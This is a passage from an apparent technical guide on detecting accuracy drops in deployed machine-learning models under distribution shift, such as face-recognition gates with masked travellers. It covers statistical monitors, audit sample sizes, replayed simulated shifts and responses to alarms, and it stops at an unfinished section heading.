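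More disagreement between models does not prove that accuracy has fallen. The published argument that it does requires disagreement to grow by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is the limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is the permitted error rate on old inputs. This condition is never met. The limit on the distance also limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that two models disagree, so disagreement can grow by at most κ, which is less than 2(κ + ε). An alarm shows that the old data do not determine the correct answers for the new inputs, but the model may still be getting them right.

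D3M can also miss a harmful shift, however many inputs it receives. It compares the largest disagreement between models on new inputs with the largest on old ones, which may already be high if the models fit the old data poorly. If each model can be wrong on 10% of old inputs, two of them can differ on up to 20%. Suppose the deployed model's error rate then rises to 15%, and no alternative differs from it on more than 15% of new inputs. That is below the 20% possible on old inputs, so D3M raises no alarm. A more accurate model reduces this risk because it limits how much the models can disagree on old inputs.

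### How D3M performed

The benchmark comparison favours D3M in two ways. Nguyen and colleagues list detection rates for the older methods that are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published with a false alarm rate of 5%, whereas D3M's rates allow 10%. The comparison also leaves out a stronger variant of Detectron that measures how uncertain the whole group of classifiers is. With 20 patients from the heart disease dataset, that variant detected the shift in 88% of trials, the basic version in 57% and D3M in 25%. With ten inputs, D3M detected the shift in 89% of trials on tissue images, 40% on newly collected photos and 38% on heart disease.

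The hospital results are more encouraging and are the strongest evidence that D3M can ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then ran it on records from each later half-year. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods.

In another test, the model, trained on patients aged 18–52, received batches with a growing share of patients from other age groups. Its performance fell clearly and D3M detected the shift. Every other method detected it too, so a simple test of the inputs would have been enough.

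### Require evidence that the model still works

When a monitor raises no alarm, an operator may assume that accuracy has held up, even if the monitor has seen too few inputs to detect a drop. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead requires evidence that accuracy has not fallen. Its filter returns either "suitable" or "inconclusive", and a batch that is too small normally counts as inconclusive.

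The developer first uses old inputs with known answers to train a small model that predicts whether each of the deployed model's answers is right, based on 12 signals such as the deployed model's confidence and energy. The average of these predictions over a batch of inputs is an estimate of the deployed model's accuracy on that batch. The filter then compares the estimates for the old test data and the new inputs, and returns "suitable" only if a statistical test rules out a fall in accuracy larger than a chosen margin.

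Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images with a margin of zero. The filter never classified the model as suitable in the roughly 8,400 trials where accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the new images. However, the trials reused three trained models and 46 batches of images, so they were much less varied than that many independent trials would be.

The limit on wrong approvals holds only if the predictions of correctness are calibrated on the new inputs, which nobody can check without correct answers. If masks leave all 12 signals looking normal, the filter will approve a failing gate. Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting the margin with a small sample of new inputs whose correct answers are known. Suppose the filter estimates 94% accuracy on the new inputs but the sample shows 85%, and its estimate for the old data was right. Subtracting the 9-point error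 changes a margin of 3 points to −6, so a new batch passes only if its estimated accuracy is at least 6 points higher than the old data's.

### Recreate the change on old inputs

If the operator knows what has changed, they can make the same change to old inputs and measure how far accuracy falls on them, as NIST did when it drew masks on old photos. Leest and colleagues turn this idea into a monitoring method called counterfactual model testing, which estimates both the model's current performance and how much performance a particular repair would restore.

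Suppose a dirty lens blurs a fifth of a gate's photos while older travellers become more common. The operator gives more weight to earlier photos of older travellers, blurs a random fifth of all the earlier photos and runs the matching software on them. If the software wrongly rejects 4% of genuine travellers, the gate's estimated error rate today is 4%. If the rate is 1.5% with the same weights but no blur, cleaning the lens should reduce wrongful rejections by 2.5 percentage points. The weights must be based on something that the blur does not affect, such as the ages in the passports.

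A method that estimates accuracy well after one kind of shift can fail after another. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses optimal transport, which pairs new inputs with old ones and carries over the old answers, on the assumption that the shift changed the inputs but not their correct answers. On the music service's data, Leest and colleagues found that optimal transport's estimate of the F1-score was off by only 0.05 when a database fault had erased listening records, but by 0.41 when subscribers really did listen less. Importance weighting had the opposite weakness, giving the poorer estimate when the database fault had erased records.

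Recreating both kinds of change generally worked better. When the music service's data had missing values and its subscribers had also changed, the combined method's estimate of the F1-score was off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. For loan defaults with missing values, however, the combined method was off by 0.034, compared with 0.029 for assuming no change.

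Leest and colleagues also followed the music service's model through 12 weeks of data with five simulated faults. Repairing the largest fault first would often have been a poor choice. In week 6, a lookup of user profiles failed for many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little, and correcting a payment table would have gained the most. In week 9, the estimate correctly showed that fixing a mistake in currency units would help most, although it understated the benefit. Without the adjustment for the changed population, the same repair looked slightly harmful.

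The estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the previous week. Leest and colleagues did not establish why, and none of the changes they recreated had the same effect. The method also depends on identifying the faults. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and tested only data in tables, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a camera with an unknown problem.

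### When every model makes the same mistake

None of the methods that rely on confidence or disagreement give a warning if the model is confidently wrong and the alternatives are wrong in the same way. D3M is especially vulnerable because its alternatives differ only in the last layer. If the earlier layers represent a masked face with features similar to a stranger's, every alternative starts from those features and may well reach the same wrong answer. Detectron trains whole classifiers, but Ginsberg and colleagues warn that it too can miss harmful shifts if its type of model is poorly suited to the task. Classifiers all trained on bare faces may also rely on the same parts of the face.

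A second algorithm from another vendor is a better check. In NIST's figures for bare faces, deepglint-002 and dahua-004 each wrongly rejected under 0.4% of genuine travellers, so they disagreed on fewer than 0.8% of them. Under the typical light-blue mask, their rejection rates were more than 15 points apart, so they must have disagreed on at least 15% of genuine travellers. An operator who ran both in spring 2020 could have seen from the rise in disagreement that something was wrong, without knowing any correct answers.

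The disagreement would not have shown which algorithm to trust. It also appeared only because one algorithm coped with masks much better than the other. If both had wrongly rejected the same 30% of travellers, they would have agreed on all of them. Similarly, if fog hides a lorry from a camera, many models may agree that the road is empty. Radar might still detect the lorry, but another model that uses the same image probably won't.

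## Measure accuracy with a small number of checked cases

Without correct answers, no method could distinguish the two airports with identical photos, where one gate rejects genuine travellers and the other rejects impostors. An officer could distinguish them in minutes by examining the passports of a few people the gate had rejected. To measure accuracy, officers must check randomly chosen people from both those the gate rejected and those it admitted.

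### How many cases to check

Suppose a gate normally gets 0.3% of attempts wrong and officers check 100 random attempts. The chance that they find at least three errors is

1 − Σ (from k = 0 to 2) C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k),

where p is the true error rate. This comes to about 0.35% at the normal rate and 88% if masks raise the rate to 5%. The table gives the chance of an alarm for this audit and two others with similarly few false alarms.

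| Attempts checked | Errors needed for an alarm | True rate 0.3% | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.17% | 1.7% | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.35% | 7.9% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.37% | 67% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Twenty checks are enough to reveal that accuracy has collapsed to 30%, but even 1,000 checks miss a rise in the error rate to 1% a third of the time. If 100 checked attempts contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

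Measuring an error rate takes far more checked cases than noticing that it has jumped. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, give a rule of thumb that 370 divided by the error rate is the number of comparisons needed to get within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence. That means 7,400 comparisons for a rate of 5% and about 123,000 for 0.3%. The rule treats comparisons as independent, so the real requirement is often higher. An operator who finds three errors in 100 cases can act on them, but 100 cases are too few to report the gate's error rate as 3%.

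### Checking the evidence after every case

Repeated audits, like repeated batch tests, produce more false alarms. If officers audit 100 attempts every day, they will get a false alarm about every nine months. If they do it every hour, they will get two or three a month. Recalculating the result after each new case also raises the risk of error. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary statistical bound that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

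Their own test allows for constant checking.

1. Calculate an upper bound on the old error rate from old cases with known answers.
2. After each newly checked case, calculate a lower bound on the new error rate, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone looks.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test also ignores harmless changes. In an experiment with three levels of artificial fog, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photo, and a set that left out the correct label counted as an error. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the densest fog consistently caused an alarm. On handwritten digits, the most harmful change was a shift in position, which would hardly bother a person.

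Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, compare the error rate with a fixed limit ε instead. They use the same kind of bet as the conformal martingales, but on errors instead of strange inputs. Each checked case multiplies the bettor's money by

1 + λ × (z − ε),

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ sets the size of the bet. With a limit of 1% and λ = 4, an error multiplies the money by 4.96 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.96. As before, an alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

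At an error rate of 30%, a bettor who starts at the same time as the shift reaches 100 after about 12 checked attempts. If officers check one traveller in ten at a gate that handles 1,000 an hour, those checks take seven minutes, and the desk overflows after 20 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, the bettor needs roughly 130 checks, which take 80 minutes, and the desk overflows after two hours.

Timans and colleagues adjust λ to the observed error rate and bet nothing while the rate is below the limit, so that they don't lose almost everything in a long calm period. They calculate the rate over a sliding window, such as the last 50 cases, because an average over a long calm history would rise too slowly. With a shorter window, the rate responds sooner, but a few chance errors can distort it more easily.

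The version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for conditions that keep changing has a similar delay because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If 10,000 checked attempts had an error rate of 0.3% and the rate then jumps to 5%, the average passes 1% only after another 1,750 checks. An operator who expects sudden shifts should therefore track the recent error rate.

A small number of checked cases can give a more precise estimate if a second model judges many unchecked ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the checked cases to correct the bias in the second model's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the second model estimates the gate's error rate at 4% on 10,000 unchecked attempts. On 200 checked attempts, it estimates 3.5%, but officers find 5%. Adding the 1.5-point difference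 to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%. The correction is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better model makes the estimate less noisy.

The researchers tested this on photos with increasing noise, using one true answer and 15 machine-made ones at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while one using only true answers raised it at about step 800. A monitor with no true answers never raised an alarm. Adding machine-made answers to the true ones therefore cut the delay by a fifth, which is useful but modest. The settings also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most operators would accept.

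### When the answers come late

Leest and colleagues note that an officer can check a passport within a minute, but a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how such delays affect a detector that monitors precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. When the correct answers were available instantly, the detector raised an alarm soon after the model got worse. With a one-week delay, the alarm came several steps later. With a one-month delay, there was no alarm within the 20 simulated steps, which was almost inevitable because a month lasted 18 steps. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait a blind period, in which only indirect evidence is available.

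*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) finds that when correct answers arrive late, the accuracy estimate simply lags behind, provided the delay is unrelated to both the model's answer and the correct one. The operator must also look back further to have enough cases. Suppose one attempt in 100 comes from an impostor and officers check a random tenth of all attempts. The operator then needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of including at least one checked impostor. If each answer takes a day to arrive and the gate handles 10,000 attempts a day, the operator must look back over about 13,000 attempts, because the latest 10,000 have no answers yet.

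Recently completed cases give a misleading error rate if some kinds of case take longer to check than others. Officers may confirm a genuine traveller immediately but spend weeks investigating a suspected impostor, so the completed cases from the past few days will contain too few impostors. An operator who reports an error rate should also report how many cases are still open.

### Measuring false matches

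Random checks rarely find a false match, so the operator should compare photos of different people instead. Comparing 1,000 new probes with 1,000 references of other people gives a million pairs. About ten should match if the false match rate (FMR) is 1 in 100,000, and about 1,000 if it is 1 in 1,000.

The test must use the same kinds of photos that the gate compares. If the gate compares masked travellers with bare-faced passport photos, a test in which both photos show masked faces measures the wrong risk. Someone should also look at the pairs that the system matches, since one person with two passports can appear as two people. If the operator expects only ten matches, a few such duplicates would distort the result.

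Because each photo appears in many pairs, one reference that looks like many people can produce dozens of false matches. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, separate the random error into a part that comes from individual pairs and a part that comes from people who appear in several pairs. For n probes and n references, the same reasoning gives approximately

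variance of the estimated FMR = FMR ÷ n² + (V_probe + V_ref) ÷ n,

where V_probe and V_ref are the variances of the false match rate from one probe to another and from one reference to another.

Suppose one photo in 100 on each side matches strangers 20 times as often as the average photo. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the million pairs produce about ten false matches, with a standard deviation of 3.3, compared with 3.2 for independent pairs. At 1 in 1,000, they produce about 1,000 false matches, with a standard deviation of 91 instead of 32, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 120,000 independent pairs. The difference matters most to a buyer who compares two good algorithms. In one simulation by Fogliato and colleagues, three of six common methods could have led a user to conclude that one of two equally accurate algorithms was worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard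 range for a proportion, adjusted for people who appear in more than one pair.

Real impostors are also harder to reject than random strangers. Someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one belonging to a person of the same sex and similar age and appearance, whereas most random pairs differ in at least one of these. The operator should therefore also calculate the FMR for pairs who are similar in these ways, and treat the overall FMR as optimistic.

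The law, or the terms on which travellers gave their photos, may forbid this reuse. In that case, a hundred volunteers could be enough to detect a large increase in false matches. If each volunteer supplies a reference photo and a new masked photo, the photos form 9,900 different-person pairs. These pairs would produce about 0.1 false matches on average at the normal rate, one at ten times that rate, and ten at a hundred times that rate, so detecting a tenfold increase would take more volunteers. The same photos also provide 100 same-person comparisons, enough for the audit in the table above.

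### Where checked cases come from, and whom they leave out

Staff can test the gate on a schedule, and because the operator knows who they are, it can tell immediately whether each result is correct. But staff know where to stand and how to look at the camera, and they include no children and few old people. Ten employees who each try ten times provide 100 attempts but only ten faces, so one face that the software cannot handle would cause ten errors. Staff also need to wear what travellers are wearing, because a test team without masks in April 2020 would have missed the errors that masks caused.

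Manual review covers real travellers, but officers at the desk normally see only those whom the gate rejected. They can count the wrong rejections, but not the impostors who got through. Prati and de Faria show that such feedback gives a biased estimate when the model's decisions determine which cases people check. A random audit avoids this bias because it also includes cases that the model would not have sent for review. Officers could check every rejected traveller and a random 1% of those admitted, as long as they count each error among the admitted travellers 100 times. One impostor found in the audit would then add 100 to the estimate, making it too erratic for a daily figure. This is another reason to measure false matches from pairs.

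Without any random checks, the operator might use the model's own estimated probabilities in place of the missing answers. Prati and de Faria do this until answers arrive, which helped in some of their tests on real data. They warn that nobody can validate the correction in a region where no answers ever arrive. Reviewers also make mistakes, perhaps more often with masked faces, and may defer to the gate's decision if they know it, so they should decide before they see it.

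A second credential or sensor can check many more cases than people can. Fingerprints can confirm a traveller's identity, but only if the traveller has already supplied them. A boarding pass can't confirm identity, because an impostor can borrow it along with the passport. In a car, radar can provide this check, although it also makes errors. Someone also has to sort and label the recordings, and limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from consistently finding its cars' low-visibility crashes.

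People who give up may leave no record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 genuine travellers cannot get through a gate, and 60 of them walk to the desk before it records a decision. The log then contains 940 attempts and 40 rejections, which gives an error rate of 4.3% when the true rate is 10%. Like the log, the audit should therefore start when a traveller steps up to the camera and end only when they get through or leave.

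### Why a count of alerts does not measure accuracy

Hospitals faced this problem in the same weeks as the airports. Many use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from one widely used program, the Epic Sepsis Model, in the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the week three weeks after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses said they were getting too many.

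Wong and colleagues say that they did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show that the pandemic reduced it. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. More of the alerts may therefore have been correct.

A rise in alerts alone doesn't show whether a model has become less accurate. Suppose a model raises an alert for 60% of patients with sepsis and 7% of other patients. If 4% of patients have sepsis, about 9% of all patients trigger an alert. That share would rise to 21% if 26% of patients had sepsis and the model worked as before. It would also rise to 21% if sepsis were no more common but the model raised an alert for 19% of patients without it. About 75 of every 100 alerts would be right if sepsis had become more common, compared with about 12 if the model had become less accurate, so doctors could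 tell the two apart by reviewing 20 random alerts.

They would also have to review patients who triggered no alert to find out how many cases the model missed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* did this for a sepsis model by applying a standard definition of sepsis to all 31,951 hospital stays it studied. At the chosen threshold, 14.5% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, or about six false alerts for every true one. The model also missed 38% of the stays with sepsis.

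## Rehearse the shift before it happens

NIST drew masks onto photos to measure how often each algorithm would fail on masked faces. That test could not show whether an operator's monitor would have detected the drop in accuracy, because detection also depends on how long the gate had been running normally and how many travellers wore masks. An operator can test this in advance by replaying recorded photos as a stream and introducing a change in appearance partway through.

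### The replay procedure

The operator first fixes the model, the monitor and the alarm threshold. Each replay then has five steps.

1. Take a stretch of recorded normal inputs with known answers, in their original order. Nobody should have used them to train or tune the monitor.
2. Pick a random moment for the change to begin, after a long normal period.
3. From that moment, apply the change to a chosen share of the inputs, and run the model and the monitor on the stream.
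4. Record any alarm before the change (a false alarm), the number of inputs between the change and the alarm (the detection delay), or the absence of any alarm by the end (a miss).
5. Run the model on the same stretch without the change. The difference in errors up to the alarm is the harm done before anyone knew.

A rehearsal that adds masks to recorded photos should assign them by person rather than by photo, since a traveller who tries again is still wearing the mask. If the monitor raises its alarm in time in all 59 independent replays, the operator can be 95% confident that it would fail to do so in fewer than 5% of cases. Replays that reuse one day's photos are not independent, so the recordings should come from many days.

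A long normal period before the shift can delay a monitor's alarm. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) followed up to 8,000 ordinary photos with photos that had one of 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity. After 8,000 ordinary photos, an existing betting monitor needed a median of 245 corrupted ones to raise an alarm, and their own needed 51. The existing monitor first has to win back what it lost on the ordinary photos. Theirs holds money in reserve and starts a new bet at every input, so the bet that starts just after the change has no losses to recover. On simulated scores, the existing monitor's delay grew from 24 inputs with no normal period to 216 after 4,000 normal inputs. A gate that handles 1,000 travellers an hour would reach 8,000 photos in only eight hours.

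Simulated shifts need to start at varying times, or the test may reward a monitor for detecting something other than the shift. *EgoOddball* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, included a detector that used only elapsed time. Because successful attempts ended early and failed ones ran to the time limit, this detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.965, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it correctly left unflagged. When all attempts lasted equally long, it scored 0.500, the same as guessing. Similarly, if every simulated shift at a gate began at noon, a monitor that reacted to the midday crowd would score well even if it could not detect the shift.

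### Replay normal days too

Some replays should contain no change. A monitor that averages one false alarm a month has a 5% chance of raising none in three months, so the operator needs about three months of recordings without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one a month.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of unchanged census data. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in credit scoring, raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 people and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. Too few false alarms can also be a warning sign. An MMD test at α = 5% should raise about 1.5 in 30 days, but Singh counted between 0 and 0.4. Something in the set-up probably made the test too conservative, and it detected almost none of the simulated shifts.

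The results should report detection delay and false alarms together. In one test by Timans and colleagues, the fastest of four options took 53 inputs on average to detect a change, but it raised false alarms at 18% of the thresholds tested. The other three averaged 176–197 inputs and raised none. The fastest option's delays had a standard deviation of 277 inputs, so some were much longer than its average.

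### Vary the share and the severity

Sensible shares to test are 5%, 50% and 100%. The first two are close to mask use in the United States in early March and late April 2020. A small share gives the monitor less evidence but also causes fewer errors, so a longer delay in detection may be acceptable.

Severity labels are a poor guide to harm. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) ran one classifier on photos with 15 kinds of corruption. The classifier got 24.7% of photos wrong with the mildest change in brightness and 93.0% wrong with the worst impulse noise. A more severe change isn't always easier to detect. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a driving model that explains its decisions in words, and counted a changed explanation as an alarm. Under severe noise, these alarms caught only 63.3% of dangerous deviations, because the planned path went wrong while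 the explanations stayed coherent. The check also needs a clean copy of each image, which a car on the road doesn't have.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* shows how much one monitor's behavior can vary from one change to the next. It tested software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, paired with a monitor that rejects an image if any of four simple properties, such as brightness, is unusual. All figures are shares of 2,212 images.

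| Change | Runway errors | Errors the monitor caught | Good images it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% |

Medium blur nearly doubled the errors, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected with no change. With mild noise, the monitor caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images, which would leave the aircraft almost none to use. An average over the three changes would not represent the monitor's performance on any of them.

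### Include changes that should not raise an alarm

Whether a change is harmless depends on the model. At the rates Ngan and colleagues measured for the typical light-blue mask, dahua-004 would exceed a limit of 1% wrongful rejections once about 4% of travellers wore masks, while deepglint-002 would exceed it only at about 31%. A replay with 10% of travellers in masks should therefore raise an alarm for dahua-004 but not for deepglint-002.

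Prinster and colleagues treated the mildest level of corruption in their photo tests as harmless and higher levels as harmful. It is safer to measure the model's error rate under each change and compare it with the tolerance. This also helps with gradual changes, because the operator can count the detection delay from when the error rate passes the tolerance.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested monitors for models that make predictions from tables of data, and scored harmless and harmful shifts separately. On average, the basic monitor raised false alarms in 50% of harmless cases and detected 80% of harmful ones. Requiring the model's confidence to drop as well before raising an alarm cut false alarms to 17% and lowered detection only to 77%, which is a good trade-off for most operators. The added requirement did not help with data from a bank's marketing campaign, where the model's confidence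 fell sharply even though the shift was harmless.

### Ways to produce the change

Drawing on stored photos is the cheapest method, and the colour, height and shape of a mask are easy to vary. For general damage to images, the usual choice is the set of common corruptions that *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* describes, with 15 kinds in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital distortions such as heavy compression. Its fog is a haze laid over the whole picture, regardless of how far away things are. A more realistic version uses the distance d to whatever each pixel shows:

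new colour = t × old colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−βd)

Here β is the density of the fog. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 metres means β = 0.03, and a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. This method needs a distance for every pixel, for instance from a laser scanner, but it lets the engineer state the fog's severity as a visibility in metres, as the requirements do.

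Relighting is harder to imitate. *EgoOddball* multiplied the brightness of its images by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which resembles a dim room but not a low sun that lights half a face and leaves the rest in shadow. A driving simulator can place the sun in the scene. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) ran 100 simulated drives. In 31 of them, the car's vision software failed without any internal sign of trouble. A monitor caught 29 of these failures, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 79%. In one drive, the car turned towards a low sun, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian had disappeared from the software's output while still nearby.

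Image generators can now produce more natural changes. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons for Stable Diffusion that let the user gradually increase snow, fog or a painted style. They made 192,168 images covering 14 kinds of change at five strengths, plus unchanged versions, and tested more than 40 classifiers. For each image, they looked for the lowest strength at which a classifier got it wrong. Failures built up gradually with snow but came abruptly with a cartoon style, and the ranking of the classifiers sometimes changed with the strength. A replay at a single strength could therefore favour the wrong product.

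A generator can also erase the object it was meant to cover in snow. Dünkel and colleagues' filter removed 88% of such images and 12% of the valid ones, while an earlier type of filter removed 90% and 36%, respectively. Losing valid images makes the test too easy, because filters tend to remove the difficult ones first. Generated images also differ from real photos even without added weather, so a monitor may react to those differences instead of the fog. Replaying generated images with the weather strength set to zero will reveal this, because the generator causes any alarm that occurs then.

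Real recordings avoid these artefacts. ACDC, for instance, pairs its adverse driving images with ones of roughly the same places in normal conditions. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, moved a classifier from one collection of aerial photos to another, and its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then tried three open-source monitoring tools. For delay, they measured only computing time, but they point out that the real delay also includes the time to fill a batch. At a gate with 1,000 travellers an hour, a batch of 64 takes almost four minutes to fill. Their detection rate also counts only shifted batches, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

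### Hold out whole kinds of change

A developer who tunes a monitor on masks, blur and fog will usually get one that detects only those changes, and the next change may be different.

In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) tested a monitor that estimates from a single image how well a person detector is working. They trained it on images damaged by computer in 17 ways. On those types of damage, its average error was 0.044, compared with 0.121 for a fixed estimate that ignores the image. When they trained it on severities 3 and 5 and tested it on severity 4, the error was 0.085, although that test also required finer distinctions. It could do worse than the fixed estimate when conditions were further from those in training.

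More tuning on familiar data may not help under hard shifts. Lawal and colleagues tuned 12 methods for predicting ranges on data from the original conditions. The gains carried over to mild shifts but were almost uncorrelated with results under hard shifts (correlation 0.04).

The remedy is to withhold some kinds of change from the developer entirely. Holding out a few foggy images is not enough if the training set contains other foggy images. With ten kinds available, the developer can tune the monitor ten times, leave out a different kind each time, and report the result for each one. The names of the changes are an unreliable way to group them, though. Becker and colleagues found that whether two kinds of damage belonged to the same family did little to predict whether they affected the detector similarly. A held-out blur may be an easy test if the training set contains another change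 with the same effect.

Testing a monitor on each change separately is necessary, but it doesn't show how the monitor will perform on a mixture. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* found 14 comparisons in which one score for spotting errors beat another on all 15 image corruptions. On new images, it could confirm that the advantage held for every possible mixture in only ten of the 14, and in one case the order reversed. The replays should therefore include combinations, such as masks in poor light.

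### Try it with real people and real weather

Simulation edits a photo that a camera has already taken, so it misses how the change would have affected the camera. For example, a dark mask can make the camera overexpose the eyes, but drawing the mask on afterwards leaves the eyes as they were. An engineer can brighten them, but has to guess by how much. The replay also omits cases where the camera fails to take a photo, which happened often in the DHS trial with real masks. Generated bad weather may also be too easy to classify. In the comparison by Dünkel and colleagues, a classifier was more accurate on generated bad weather than on real photos of it, probably because the real photos also varied in quality and size.

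A small trial can check the simulation. Fifty volunteers could walk through the actual gate twice, once with bare faces and once in their own masks, and the engineer could draw masks on the bare-faced photos. If the monitor scores the real masks as less unusual than the drawn ones, the replays underestimate how long detection will take. The equivalent for a car is to drive the same road on clear and foggy mornings, and towards a low sun, with objects at known distances.

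### Reading the results

The following figures are invented. A gate handles 1,000 genuine travellers an hour and normally rejects 0.3% of them. Its operator tolerates a rejection rate of at most 1%. The desk can absorb 100 extra people, and staff need ten minutes to open more desks, during which 167 travellers arrive. The acceptable delay before an alarm is therefore 100 ÷ (new rate − 0.3%) − 167 travellers. The developer tuned the monitor on masks, without any examples of glare. Each row covers 200 replays, which continue for 20,000 travellers after the change. The monitor should raise an alarm within the acceptable delay for masks and glare, and no alarm for hats.

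| Change | Travellers affected | Wrongful rejections | Acceptable delay | Median delay | Extra rejections by then | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 5% | 1.8% | 6,570 | 2,600 | 39 | 98% |
| Masks | 50% | 15.2% | 510 | 90 | 13 | 100% |
| Masks | 100% | 30.0% | 170 | 40 | 12 | 100% |
| Glare (held out) | 5% | 1.3% | 9,990 | No alarm | – | 3% |
| Glare (held out) | 50% | 10.2% | 850 | 1,900 | 187 | 8% |
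| Glare (held out) | 100% | 20.0% | 340 | 310 | 61 | 56% |
| Winter hats | 5% | 0.3% | – | – | – | 99% |
| Winter hats | 50% | 0.3% | – | – | – | 90% |
| Winter hats | 100% | 0.3% | – | – | – | 61% |

The monitor meets the requirements for masks. It detects the change after 2,600 travellers, and so few of them wear masks that only 39 extra people have gone to the desk by then.

It fails on glare. When glare affects everyone, the median delay of 310 is within the limit of 340, so a buyer who saw only the median would have approved it, but the alarm comes too late or not at all in 44% of replays. It does worse when glare affects half the travellers, because the delay grows faster than the harm shrinks, and the desk overflows long before the typical alarm.

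When everyone wears a hat, the monitor raises an alarm in 39% of replays. These alarms are false, but if cold weather arrives once a year, they use little of the budget of one false alarm a month. The operator also replayed six months of normal recordings and got one alarm. That puts the true rate below about 0.8 a month with 95% confidence, so the monitor meets the budget.

The operator could install the monitor for masks and deal with glare separately, by shading the windows or adding a check for overexposed photos. If the developer adds glare to the training examples instead, the next round of replays will need a new held-out change, because glare will no longer test how the monitor handles an unfamiliar one.

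## Respond to an alarm

In the replays with half of all travellers in masks, the monitor raised its alarm after 13 extra people had gone to the desk. Another 149 follow every hour, so the operator has about 35 minutes before the desk reaches its limit of 100. Some responses work within seconds and others take months, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones and use the time they gain to prepare the rest.

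### Ask for a better photo

Operators can use a screen at the gate to ask travellers to lower their masks for a moment. In the November 2020 study by Ngan and colleagues, the median newer algorithm's false non-match rate (FNMR) rose to about 6 times its bare-face level when masks left the nose uncovered, about 20 times when masks were worn normally, and about 30 times when masks reached almost to the eyes.

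Suppose a gate with an FNMR of 0.3% on bare faces handles 10,000 genuine travellers a day, all in masks. With those factors, it would falsely reject 600 of them if they wore their masks normally and 180 if they lowered them. If the gate asks only the 600 people it rejected to lower their masks, at least 420 of them should get through on the second attempt. The prompt has to specify what to change, because a second photo taken the same way may produce the same error. A second attempt also gives impostors another chance, which could roughly double the share who get through.

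Some people can't lower their masks for medical or religious reasons, and doing so in a pandemic risks infection. A car has fewer ways to get a clearer image, since it can clean its lens but can't clear fog.

### Use another credential or sensor

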